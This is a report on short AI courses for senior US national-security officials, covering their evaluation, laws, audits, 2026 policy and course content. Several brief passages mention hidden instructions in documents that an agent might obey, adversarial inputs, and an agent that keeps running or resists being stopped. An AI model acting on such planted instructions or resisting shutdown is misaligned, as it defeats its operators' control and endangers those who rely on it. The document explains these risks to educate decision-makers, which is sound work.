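# Short Courses on Advanced AI and Catastrophic Risk for Senior National-Security Officials

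## Who the courses are for and how their effect is judged

Short courses on advanced AI for senior national-security officials are non-degree programmes, usually one to five days long. Generals, admirals and senior civil servants attend them to learn what AI systems can do, how they fail and what large-scale harm they could cause. Governments, universities and private firms have offered such courses since about 2020. Most participants have no technical training, but they decide how a state buys, uses and guards against AI. No published trial appears to have tested a course on catastrophic risk with senior officials, so judgements of the courses' effect rely heavily on studies of other training.

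### The audience and its decisions

Senior officials here are generals and admirals, colonels and navy captains close to that rank, and civilians of equal standing, such as members of the US Senior Executive Service. They set the requirements for a new system, find the money for it, and decide when a unit may start to use it. They accept or reject its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They also advise ministers and take charge when something goes wrong.

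One decision by a senior official can bind a whole department. In October 2026, the Pentagon started a trial of AI for handling classified material (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*, deputy secretary Steve Feinberg gave the Air Force 180 days for a small first deployment. He wrote that if the pilot succeeds, the tool will eventually become the single reference for all of the department's original classification decisions. Josh Wallin, a defence analyst, warned that an AI-backed system could misclassify documents faster, and he wanted to know which checks would deal with the errors. An official doesn't need to be able to write software to ask that, but one who assumes that computers either work or crash is unlikely to think of it.

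The number of people these decisions affect has grown quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put its AI users at 1.5 million in May 2026, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). By the end of August, GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for commercial AI models, had drawn more than 1.7 million unique users (Military Times, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). That figure includes anyone who has ever used the platform, so it is a poor measure of how many people rely on it. But Navy leaders had already required their organisations to move their generative-AI work on sensitive unclassified information to the platform by 30 April.

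### An example: approving an agent for a military network

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It searches files, runs programs, sends messages and chooses its next step based on what it finds. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that a Pentagon task force built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force, said it cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

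Suppose staff recommend that a general let a similar agent work across a command's whole network. Each line of their recommendation may be true, but the general will find it hard to know what it leaves out.

| What the staff report | What the general must know to question it |
|---|---|
| The agent reduces 100 hours of work to 15. | Who timed it and on which tasks, and how many errors people had to find and correct afterwards. |
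| The model has passed security testing. | What the testers looked for. Protection of data from intruders is a separate matter from correct answers or sound actions. |
| The agent opens only files that its users may open. | An agent can combine several permitted files into a conclusion more sensitive than any of them. |
| It did well in trials. | Whether the trials included hostile material, such as a document with hidden instructions that the agent might obey as if they came from its user. |
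| A person approves every important action. | How many approvals that person faces in an hour, and how strong automation bias is: the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence says it is wrong. |
| We can switch it off. | Who may do so at night, how long it takes, and which of the agent's actions nobody can reverse. |

The head of the team that built the tool reported the time saving, which is a reason to ask for an independent measurement before applying the figure to a different network. Military Times reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency help test models before they join GenAI.mil, and that ChatGPT's accreditation there covers certain sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon is separately developing AI for classified networks and combat. A general who is told that a model is "already approved" therefore has to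 ask which network and what work the approval covers.

Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, makes the point about combined files. In his hypothetical case, an AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness reports and deployment data, all properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system's answer is an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security products, so Lee has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but his reasoning does not depend on those products. It bears directly on how the command should classify what the agent writes.

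### How executive education differs from other training

A briefing could give the general most of this for one agent. But it lasts perhaps an hour, deals with the matter at hand, and often comes from the staff who want the approval. It does little to prepare the general for the next proposal, which will have a different weak point.

A year at a war college leaves time for reading, essays and examination, but it takes officers away from their posts for months, and many attend before they are senior enough to make these decisions. Mass online training reaches very large numbers of people cheaply, but it gives clerks and admirals the same material and usually includes no discussion.

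Executive education falls between these forms. It takes days instead of months, participants do little reading and take no exam, and much of the value is supposed to come from the other participants. Roberto Fernandez, a faculty director of a three-day course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described its aim as "smart consumers at the command level" in MIT's *Educating National Security Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Major John Radovan, who helped start the course, wanted all the services to share a vocabulary and a way of thinking about AI, which separate briefings for each command are unlikely to produce.

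Some short military courses train people who will use AI or make tools with it, so length alone does not make a course executive education. *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) describes a two-day course that faculty from the US Army War College taught in February 2026 to soldiers and civilian staff of the Pennsylvania Army National Guard. Participants practised deciding which parts of a task to hand to AI and which to keep. *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026), from the US military's news service, DVIDS, describes a 48-hour elective at the Army's staff college, not much longer than a five-day working week, in which 130 officers learned how language models work and built agents for their next units. A senior official, who may never use such tools, has to judge the ones that others have made.

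### The basic risk terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a rule about "frontier" systems applies to different products from one year to the next. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the US government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. AI researchers use the term more narrowly, for a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A newcomer could easily mistake an office's new name for a description of what its software can do.

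Misuse is people using an AI system to do harm, for example to build a weapon or attack a network. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. If an intruder takes over the agent from the earlier example and has it copy secret files, that is misuse. If the agent carries on after its operators tell it to stop, and they cannot make it stop, they have lost control of it. If it deletes the wrong records and an operator halts it within a minute, that is an accident, possibly a serious one, but not a loss of control. These problems need different remedies, so an official who groups all three as "AI risk" will find it hard to say which safeguard is missing.

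Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society's basic functions. Existential risk is narrower and covers human extinction or permanent collapse. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the two by what states can cope with. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and cannot be managed at first, while an existential event threatens to overwhelm every state. Emergencies and disasters, which local and regional authorities handle, rank lower. This scale suits people who already plan for crises by asking who responds. It is also somewhat broader than a definition based on deaths, since CNAS counts a national financial meltdown as a possible catastrophe. Its other examples include biological attack and accidental military exchanges that begin in AI-enabled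 command systems.

CNAS classes loss of control as a technical safety problem and automation bias as a problem of fitting AI into larger organisations, and it expects catastrophe to come mostly from several such problems occurring together. For teaching, how the problems combine matters more than how they are labelled. A modest technical fault in the general's agent, for example, could become serious only because a tired reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen.

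### The four Kirkpatrick levels

The usual scheme for judging training comes from Donald Kirkpatrick, an American training scholar, who set out four levels in 1959 and 1960: participants' reaction, what they learned, how they behave at work, and the results for the organisation.

Organisers most often collect participants' reactions. Lieutenant General Brian Robinson, who took the MIT course, praised its group exercises because they forced participants to form relationships with people they did not know. His comment is evidence that he valued the exercises, but it does not show what he learned from them.

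Measuring what participants learn requires a test. In the staff-college elective, the working agents that officers completed before graduating served as the test. A course for generals could give each participant an approval request with six planted flaws before the teaching and a new one afterward, and count how many flaws they find each time.

Behaviour concerns what participants do back at work. The elective's instructors expect their 130 graduates to spread agent-building through their next units, but someone would have to visit those units to learn whether they do. A general might show a change in behaviour by sending back a real request because it has no plan for shutting the agent down.

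Results, the fourth level, are changes in the organisation, such as fewer incidents, lower costs or faster work. The fall from 100 hours to 15 is a result in this sense, but it came from a team working inside a unit, so it is not evidence about the effect of a course. OPM's *Planning & Evaluating*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, requires federal agencies to evaluate training at this level every year by determining how well it contributes to their mission.

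In practice, evaluation has often stopped at participants' reactions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites industry surveys from the mid-1990s in which companies collected reactions to over 90 per cent of courses, tested learning in about a third, checked behaviour for about a tenth and measured results for almost none. This is a problem if good scores at one level don't predict good scores at the next. To test whether they do, Alliger and colleagues pooled correlations from 34 studies. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

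How much people liked their training had almost no correlation (0.02) with what they had learned by the end of it. When all kinds of reaction were combined, the correlation with learning was 0.08. The correlation between learning and later behaviour at work was 0.11, which means that differences in learning account for about one per cent of the differences in behaviour. This correlation is weak partly because some of the measures were mismatched, for instance a test on one part of the course and a supervisor's rating of overall performance. Where both measures stayed close to what the course had taught, the average correlation rose only to 0.16.

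Asking trainees whether the training would be useful predicted its effect better than asking whether they liked it. Judgements of usefulness correlated at 0.26 with learning and at 0.18 with behaviour, though the second figure rests on only three correlations. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees know the workplace they are going back to and can tell whether it will let them apply the training. That explanation is plausible for a course on a planning method, but less so for one on catastrophic risk, because hardly any official has handled an AI catastrophe and could say from experience what would have helped.

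Low correlations mean that the people who score well at one level are often not those who score well at the next, which can happen even when training works. In *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) combined 162 sources to estimate the size of the effect in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores spread. The averages were almost identical across the levels, from 0.60 to 0.63, but they came from different studies, so they do not show that learning passes intact into work. In the 17 cases where researchers had measured both learning and behaviour on the same course, the effect was 0.66 for learning and 0.44 for behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 75 per cent of the comparison group on the test and about 67 per cent at work.

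Arthur and colleagues attribute the drop partly to workplaces that give people no chance to use what they have learned. The studies they reviewed end in 2000 and cover ordinary organisational training, so the figures may not apply to generals learning about AI. If anything, the obstacle seems larger for generals, who may wait a year for the first request to approve an AI agent and may have changed post by then. Participants can also leave a course more confident in their judgement without judging any better, and experiments have found that national-security officials are already overconfident.

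### Faster adoption and better caution

Judging a course at the third and fourth levels requires deciding which behaviour counts as success, and Kirkpatrick's scheme provides no way to decide this. Organisers want leaders both to adopt AI faster and to recognise when it is dangerous.

Since January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership has favored moving fast. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, told commanders in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him. Alignment is the fit between what a system does and what its makers and users intend. He also told them to manage the speed of development and the rate of adoption as decisive variables. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers such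 as testing and the "authority to operate", the formal permission to run a system on a network, as operational risks. A special team may waive requirements that do not come from statute. The general's decision about the agent involves the same trade-off between the risks of delay and the risks of imperfect alignment.

A critic in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy measures success by the rate of deployment and not by reliability. The instruction on adoption rates supports the claim about deployment. The claim that reliability is not a measure of success is an inference, since commanders can count deployments and still insist on reliable systems, although they tend to give more attention to numbers their superiors ask for every month.

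The aims need not always conflict. CNAS argues that a better grasp of large-scale risk could let the United States proceed with more confidence and avoid accidents that turn the public against AI, and it warns officials against fixating on worst cases. An official who understands how agents fail can approve a harmless proposal quickly instead of sending it to committees out of vague unease. The push for adoption helped bring about the National Guard course, but even that course taught people to ask whether a task should involve AI at all. However, CNAS does not support its argument with measurements of officials who have had such teaching.

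The standards of adoption and caution conflict most when it is unclear whether a system is ready. Suppose a general returns from a course and holds back an AI agent for three more weeks of tests against hostile documents. Judged by adoption rates, the course has made the general slower, but judged by caution it has succeeded, provided that the agent needed the tests. An evaluator who counts only the systems a commander approves or refuses cannot tell whether the delay was justified. Someone with technical knowledge has to establish separately which proposals deserved approval.

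## What laws, strategies and audits require

Official U.S. texts on AI education mostly treat faster adoption as success. In 2019, Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan AI teaching for the armed forces. The department responded by giving senior leaders priority, mainly so that they would speed up the use of AI. There is plenty of evidence about what officials ordered, some about the courses offered, and very little about their funding or how many generals took them.

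### Section 256 and the Pentagon's response

Section 256 of the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year required the Secretary of Defense to produce, within 270 days, a strategy for educating "service members in relevant occupational fields" about AI, with a plan for carrying it out. Congress uses the yearly authorisation act to set defence policy and approve programmes, and provides the money through separate appropriation acts.

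Congress listed what the basic curriculum had to include:

- the design of AI systems, and software coding
- possible military uses, and the effects on strategy and doctrine
- how AI reaches decisions through machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote
- ethics, bias and weaknesses in the technology
- opportunities and risks.

The secretary could add other subjects. The section does not mention generals or civilians, so a strategy for analysts and programmers alone might have satisfied it.

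The Department of Defense responded to section 256 in September 2020 with its *DoD AI Education Strategy*. It chose to extend the mandate to its whole workforce, including reservists and civilian employees. Prioritizing senior leaders was therefore the department's own decision, and a later secretary could probably drop that priority without breaching section 256.

The planners judged that the Pentagon could not compete with companies for large numbers of AI experts, and that training everyone at once would cost too much. So they planned to direct new investment first to senior leaders, who control policy and resources, and to the teams that build and deliver AI tools. Ordinary users would be trained when their units got the tools. To plan this, the department sorted its people into six groups, which it called archetypes.

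| Group | Who belongs to it | What they should be able to do after the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Generals, admirals and senior civilian executives | Set out a vision for AI, recognise possible uses and decide how to apply AI ethically |
| Drive AI | Managers of AI projects, staff and purchases | Choose a team, compare possible uses and lead an AI project |
| Create AI | Researchers, engineers, testers and data scientists | Build AI applications and make them work across a large organisation |
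| Embed AI | Technicians working alongside users | Prepare data and fix faults in the field |
| Facilitate AI | Product owners, interface designers and other technical staff | Turn users' needs into features and make a system's output clear |
| Employ AI | End users, the majority of the workforce | Interpret an AI system's output and use it in a decision |

### What senior leaders were to know

The Lead AI group is small. Using 2017 figures, the Department of Defense estimated, only to an order of magnitude, that it had fewer than 1,000 military personnel and between 1,000 and 10,000 civilians. The group consisted of officials who write policy on AI, commanders who carry out that policy, and heads of non-combat agencies, such as the Defense Health Agency. They needed similar skills but would apply them differently. For example, a policy official might revise doctrine to account for AI, while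 an agency head would look for efficiency gains.

Senior leaders had to understand what AI could do for defence and how to write AI and data policies for their organisations. They also had to know how to employ staff with AI skills, and how to manage change and allocate resources as AI made work more efficient. The first responsibility on their list was to "be inspired by AI and able to inspire the organization".

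Of the three learning outcomes for this group, the ethical application of AI is the most closely related to safety, but none of the three requires a leader to recognise a weak test, refuse a proposal or stop a system. The strategy requires that kind of knowledge of other groups. Test engineers, who belong to the Create AI group, must identify how AI fails and describe how a system performs outside its intended conditions. End users must be able to spot questionable outputs.

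Some division of labour makes sense, since generals won't run the tests themselves. But the engineer's findings go to a senior official, who has to judge whether the tests covered the conditions that matter, and the strategy sets no learning outcome for that judgement. Leaders' courses might still cover the subject, because the department placed bias and technical weaknesses under one of its eight subject areas, "AI applications", and opportunities and risks under another, "foundational concepts". It defined three depths of knowledge, from basic to advanced, and deliberately left some competencies out of the senior leaders' programme.

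The department recommended a mix of teaching methods for senior leaders. It described the timetable as guidance for its component organisations to adapt, so the strategy did not require any general to complete a fixed number of hours. The strategy did call for a standard test before each programme and further assessment during it.

The planners intended to take course content from industry, except on subjects specific to defence, such as the responsible military use of AI. They wanted the teaching to keep up with the technology without employing a large staff to write it. Companies know their current systems well, but those hoping to sell to the Pentagon have little reason to dwell on how their products fail. Having the department write the lessons on responsible use reduces this problem only if those lessons cover technical failure as well as ethics.

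### How the department planned to measure success

The strategy has twelve indicators of success, in three sets. The first covers how many AI use cases the department has delivered, how many of its components have delivered any, and what share of graduates work in roles involving AI. The second counts the people who enrol and finish, and the components they come from, partly against targets. The third covers the teaching, through test scores before and after the programme, the satisfaction of participants and their components, and the cost per person.

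The plan measures satisfaction, which is the first level of the Kirkpatrick scale, and test scores, which are the second. The tests make it better than the usual practice of collecting only reactions. But the plan barely measures behaviour at work. Its nearest indicator is the share of graduates in AI roles, which is of little use for evaluating the course's effect on a commander whose post involves AI anyway.

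To measure results, the plan uses the number of delivered use cases. This number can rise because budgets grow or better models come out, even if the courses achieve nothing. It also doesn't count justified delays or refusals. The Joint AI Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's main AI office, was to report the figures within the department.

### Funding and delivery

The Department of Defense acknowledged that teaching on this scale would need significant resources but had not yet worked out how much. The JAIC was to estimate the cost during the pilot phase and include it in the department's multi-year spending plan. The strategy is therefore evidence that the department intended to pay for senior leaders' courses, but it did not set a budget for them.

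Pilots were planned for the 2021 fiscal year and wider teaching from 2022. The first pilot, in October 2020, enrolled 84 specialists in purchasing and requirements, although the strategy also listed senior leaders as a priority. DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD* reports that executive education followed, with Lead AI run as an in-person seminar for generals and admirals. The pilots together were for thousands of employees, but that total does not show how many were senior leaders. Greg Allen, then the JAIC's head of policy, said the centre was most pleased to hear from past participants who had used their learning at work. Such reports are encouraging, but participants who found no use for a course are less likely to send one.

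By 2023 the JAIC had become part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The office's course catalogue (CDAO, 2023) listed Lead AI under a new name and in two versions, one for generals, admirals and their civilian equivalents, and one for the rank just below. The catalogue shows only that the course was offered, which is weaker evidence than an attendance record.

### Proposals in Congress in 2021

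Members of Congress tried in 2021 to put executive education into law. Representative James Langevin's proposal, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 4350* (2021), would have required a short course on emerging technologies for senior civilian leaders. Section 216 of a Senate committee's version of the 2022 authorisation bill concerned executive education on emerging technologies for military as well as civilian leaders.

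Senator Mike Rounds also sponsored a bill to teach generals, admirals and senior civilians about emerging technologies. According to a summary in The Lobby News' *Emerging Technologies Professional Military Education Act of 2021*, the teaching would prepare them for how the technologies might be used in the department's military and business activities. Such a course could include a lesson on failure, but an organiser could fulfil the stated purpose by teaching only promising uses.

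The Lobby News' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* records that the 2022 authorisation act became law on 27 December 2021. The two chambers often rewrite or drop provisions before the final vote, so a section in a committee's bill does not show that Congress made executive education compulsory. The three proposals are evidence that legislators in both chambers saw a gap in senior leaders' knowledge.

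### What the auditors found

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, concluded in 2021 that a shortage of AI talent was among the greatest obstacles to the Pentagon being ready for AI by 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's planning and found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023, GAO-24-105645) that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills.

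The department had approved five AI work roles, which are standard descriptions of specialist jobs and the skills they need. But it had not yet entered the roles in its personnel systems or decided what qualifications they required, and it had no deadline for doing either. When the JAIC interviewed 16 defence organisations in 2021, 11 gave the lack of a definition as a reason for not having begun an AI workforce strategy.

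CDAO officials told GAO that they were waiting for the federal personnel office to finish its guidance on AI jobs. GAO did not accept this as a reason for delay, noting that one of the Pentagon's remaining steps could take until January 2025, well after the personnel office expected to finish, so the department could begin at once.

The auditors also found that the department's performance plan named AI expertise and literacy as a major management challenge, but its plan for managing civilian staff did not mention the problem. A later version of the staff plan added pilot schemes for recruiting AI talent, with measures such as how long hiring takes. Those measures cannot show whether current senior officials understand AI.

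GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon partly agreed with each. In August 2024 the Pentagon said it would code the work roles by September 2026 and complete other steps by March 2027, but would need extra funding to do so. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Two recommendations remained open, and the Pentagon had partly addressed the third.

This audit examined recruitment, the definition of the workforce and the consistency of plans. It did not examine the education of senior leaders, and it mentions the 2020 priority for them only as background. The gap it found matters less for generals than for specialists, because rank already identifies nearly everyone in the Lead AI group. But rank does not show which generals approve AI systems, and they need a course most urgently.

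### The changes of 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in January. Its seven initial projects were meant to set the standard for how the department carries out work. Each was to have one accountable leader, an aggressive timeline and measurable outcomes, and failures were to be used to learn faster. Learning through failure suits a scheduling tool, whose mistakes are easy to correct, but it is much riskier for an agent on a live network, and a leader has to be able to tell these cases apart. The strategy also draws on new money from Congress to speed up military AI, but that money is for AI integration in general and is not evidence of a budget for teaching senior leaders.

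On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as an order to speed up AI adoption that also revokes some of the previous administration's restrictions. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox Exec Ned Miller Highlights Opportunities in NSPM-11*, the memo also requires the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to establish a curriculum to teach their workforces what AI can do for their missions and what its limitations are. This requirement is broader than section 256, which covered only service members, and it extends to the intelligence agencies. It does not guarantee a course designed for generals.

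Other parts of NSPM-11 affect what senior officials need to know. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, and must review it every year. A course that teaches the directive will need checking just as often. Commanders and agency directors are also accountable for keeping up with the rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

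The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change an AI system on which the government relies. *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes a White House statement that adds the words "without prior approval". The requirement protects a unit from losing a tool during an operation, but it means officials cannot count on a supplier to step in quickly if a system misbehaves, so they need their own means of stopping it.

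An executive order of 29 September switched the government to the term "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, and the Pentagon said existing programmes would continue. The renaming therefore creates no duty to teach anyone about systems far more capable than people.

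In November, Mark Gorak, a senior official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, announced that AI would become a mandatory part of training for all cybersecurity roles. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this workforce numbers about 240,000, with 24,000 posts unfilled. The announcement does not cover commanders who decide whether to let an AI agent onto a network.

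In July 2026 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) still listed the 2020 strategy as a resource in its *Pathway to AI Readiness*. The same page includes self-assessment questions about how organisations plan to raise AI literacy among senior leaders and how they measure the effectiveness of their training. A command that has no answers to these questions does not break any rule.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

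Neither Section 256 nor the 2020 strategy's learning outcomes for senior leaders require teaching on catastrophic risk or loss of control. The closest wording in the law is "potential weakness in artificial intelligence technology" and "opportunities and risks". An instructor could use either item to explain how an AI system might help someone build a weapon, or how operators might lose the ability to stop an agent, but could also satisfy both by covering only biased data and software faults.

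NSPM-11 comes closer to addressing loss of control, because it requires the AI systems that national security relies on to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" (as quoted by Mondaq). But that requirement applies to the systems, and the training instruction, as ExecutiveBiz summarises it, covers only applications and limitations. An official could attend a briefing on limitations that covers only factual errors, and then sign a statement that a system is controllable without having learned what evidence would support that claim.

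## What existing courses teach

Courses for senior national-security officials mostly teach how AI works and how an organisation can adopt it. Their published outlines include some risks, such as attacks on AI systems, privacy and ethics, but catastrophic risk and loss of control do not appear in the outlines of the best-documented American courses. Teaching focused on those subjects comes from a small private firm, which appears to have published no syllabus, and from policy groups whose events last hours instead of days.

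### MIT's AI for National Security Leaders

This three-day course grew out of talks in 2019 between senior Air Force leaders and the AI Accelerator, a joint programme of the Department of the Air Force and MIT. Major John Radovan and his team at the Accelerator began building it in February 2020. After a pilot, he recruited engineering professors to revise the curriculum and business-school staff to tailor it to its audience. MIT launched the new version in the summer of 2022 and finished teaching the fifth group in April 2023. Participants came from every branch of the US military, and a few came from other NATO militaries.

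The first half explains AI, machine learning, deep learning and the role of data. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple calculations that a computer adjusts during training. This half also covers the pitfalls, which MIT lists as privacy, ethics and manipulation of AI systems by adversaries. Manipulation here means giving a system an input designed to fool it, such as a painted pattern that makes image-recognition software mistake a tank for a truck. The pitfalls share a day and a half with the technical basics, so each probably gets an hour or two at most.

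Midway through the second day, the course moves from technology to organisation. Participants consider how to bring AI into their own units, and the teachers give them a framework for a strategy. Colonel Michelle Goyette, who directed a strategic education programme at the Army War College and took the course, praised this order because participants first learn how data feeds AI and then leave with a way to plan for it.

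Participants are meant to do much of their learning in groups, which return to an exercise as the instructors introduce new concepts. *Security leaders learn AI fundamentals through MIT course* (Chase) describes a session on 16–18 May with more than 30 American and foreign officials. It probably took place in 2022, when the CDAO had just been formed and its predecessor, the JAIC, still had a chief of staff. The officials watched a demonstration in a research laboratory and talked to a dozen or so airmen about their AI projects. In an exercise called "Blueprints for Action", teams proposed AI solutions to real problems in their areas of responsibility.

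That exercise trains people to find uses for AI. It would also train them to judge proposals if each team examined another team's blueprint and wrote down what evidence would make them reject it. MIT's instructors may already do something like this, but neither MIT nor Chase mentions it.

One participant's account suggests that officials can easily take "challenges" to mean obstacles to adoption. Brigadier General David Warshaw, of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, came to learn what AI could offer and how to turn that into a strategy. He told Chase that he had learned about some of the challenges as well as the opportunities, and gave the example of the vast amount of data that intelligence sensors produce. That is a difficulty in using AI rather than a harm AI causes. Warshaw's agency deals with weapons of mass destruction, so he was well placed to ask whether AI could help someone build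 one.

MIT Sloan's *AI for National Security Leaders* has eight faculty members. Four work on computing or engineering, and four on management, marketing or information systems. None holds a post in biology, nuclear policy or international security. They could still teach loss of control, which is partly a technical subject and partly an organisational one, but the course would probably need a guest lecturer to cover the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

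It is unclear whether the course still runs. In July 2026 MIT Sloan was advertising it at $5,900 but listed no session dates, only "Dates Coming Soon".

### The Pentagon's executive course

The CDAO's own course was first called Lead AI, the 2020 education strategy's name for its group of senior leaders, and later became Leading Data and AI-Enabled Organizations. The first session, on 7–9 June 2022, was for about two dozen generals, admirals and senior civilians. Schehl (2022), in *NPS, Partners Develop Executive Course on AI/ML Foundations for Senior Leaders*, reports that the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, developed the course with Stanford University and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI hosted one of the session's three days.

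The subjects included neural networks, programme management, ethics, experiments with units in the field, and human–machine teaming (the division of work between people and AI systems). The organisers also included classified AI projects, and no public outline could show what participants heard about those. Ann Rondeau, the school's president, told the group that they did not all need to master the technology, but that it was important "to be able to ask those hard questions". The general in the earlier example needs a similar ability when staff propose an AI agent.

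By 2023 the CDAO had written down what participants should be able to do. The list in CDAO's *FY 2023 Training Catalog* (2023) has six objectives:

- explain the differences between machine learning, computer vision and the processing of human language
- evaluate how obtaining and cleaning data affects a project's time and cost
- discuss how to prepare a workforce for AI adoption
- use the benefits and limitations of AI to evaluate current and future uses in the department
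- explain and carry out the basic steps of funding, building and operating an AI system
- recognise when the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI apply.

The fourth objective comes closest to the judgement a senior official has to make. A teacher could meet it by giving participants a flawed proposal and asking them to find the flaws. But the objective also covers choosing the most beneficial first use of AI, and a class could spend all its time on that.

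The last objective is the best opportunity to teach loss of control. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and one of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Teaching that principle seriously means explaining how a system might resist an attempt to stop it or act too fast for the attempt to work, but an instructor who is short of time can read out the five principles without explaining this.

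The CDAO expected participants to read for three to eight hours before arriving. Both versions of the course had the same objectives, but the one for generals, admirals and their civilian equivalents focused on strategy, while the one for the rank just below focused on operations. The more practical questions about running an AI system were therefore probably more prominent in the junior version, although the senior group more often makes the final decision on approval.

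The CDAO's course and MIT's overlapped heavily. Of the seven sessions for the top ranks in the 2023 catalogue, four were at MIT and three at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, where the course lasted two days. Applicants for the MIT sessions had to register with AI for National Security Leaders. A general who took the Pentagon's course in March 2023 had very probably taken MIT's, so the two outlines should not count as independent evidence of what American executive courses teach.

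The programme grew quickly. CDAO's *Leading Data and AI-Enabled Organizations FY24 Schedule* (2024) lists at least 13 three-day sessions at MIT, Johns Hopkins and the Naval Postgraduate School between January and May 2024. If each class was the size of the first one, these sessions offered about 310 places. The 2020 strategy put the military part of the Lead AI group at fewer than 1,000 people, so the course could have reached a large share of generals and admirals within a year or two. The split of places between generals and admirals, civilians, and officers awaiting promotion is not public.

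Participants at the first session liked the course. Major General Mark Slocum said that it taught AI from a leader's perspective, with examples relevant to his command. Major General Stacey Hawkins said that it had accelerated Air Combat Command's efforts to make AI part of its mission culture. If so, the course had an effect at the fourth Kirkpatrick level (results for the organisation). But Hawkins gave no example, and the school that ran the course published his comment within three months. Both generals praised the course for helping them adopt AI, and neither mentioned a proposal that it had given him reason to doubt.

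The evidence that the course continues is weaker than the evidence that it once flourished. In June 2026, the latest schedule among CDAO's *Resources* was for the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September 2025. However, the office had added nothing to that list since January 2025, so the missing schedule may only mean that nobody was updating the list. Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office launched a new website when it changed its name in November 2026. The course may continue under another name too.

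### Shorter, broader and foreign programmes

Other programmes spend only part of their time on AI. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held what it called a half-day course on space, AI and cyber capabilities on 2 June 2026. The council's *Executive training course* (2026) lists six sessions between 8:30 am and 2:30 pm, with lunch. One covers AI in strategic decisions, and its themes include "risks of algorithmic escalation and strategic instability".

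Algorithmic escalation happens when automated systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. One side's software might classify a satellite manoeuvre as the start of an attack and recommend a higher state of alert, which the other side's software then classifies as a threat. Between nuclear powers, that could lead to catastrophe. The session also covered AI-enabled intelligence, autonomous systems and the governance of military AI. There were six sessions in six hours, so escalation may have received about 15 minutes.

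The Near East South Asia (NESA) Center, a Pentagon institution that teaches foreign officials, brought 50 senior security professionals from 35 countries to Washington on 13–17 April 2026. The programme, described in the NESA Center's *Senior Executive Forum* (2026), covered AI together with advanced computing, supply chains and cyber defence, and included tabletop exercises, in which participants make decisions in an unfolding scenario. It focused mainly on the weaknesses that digital technology creates in critical systems. An earlier forum, on 9–13 February, taught 33 officials about missile defence, drones and other new technology, according to the NESA Center.

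Harvard Kennedy School's *Senior Executives in National and International Security* is a one-week programme for generals, ministers, and members of parliaments and royal families. Its seven subjects include China, the world economy, regional security and technology, and AI is one topic under technology, alongside cyber and space. Such a programme can place AI within strategy, which a course on AI alone may neglect, but it has little time to explain how AI systems fail.

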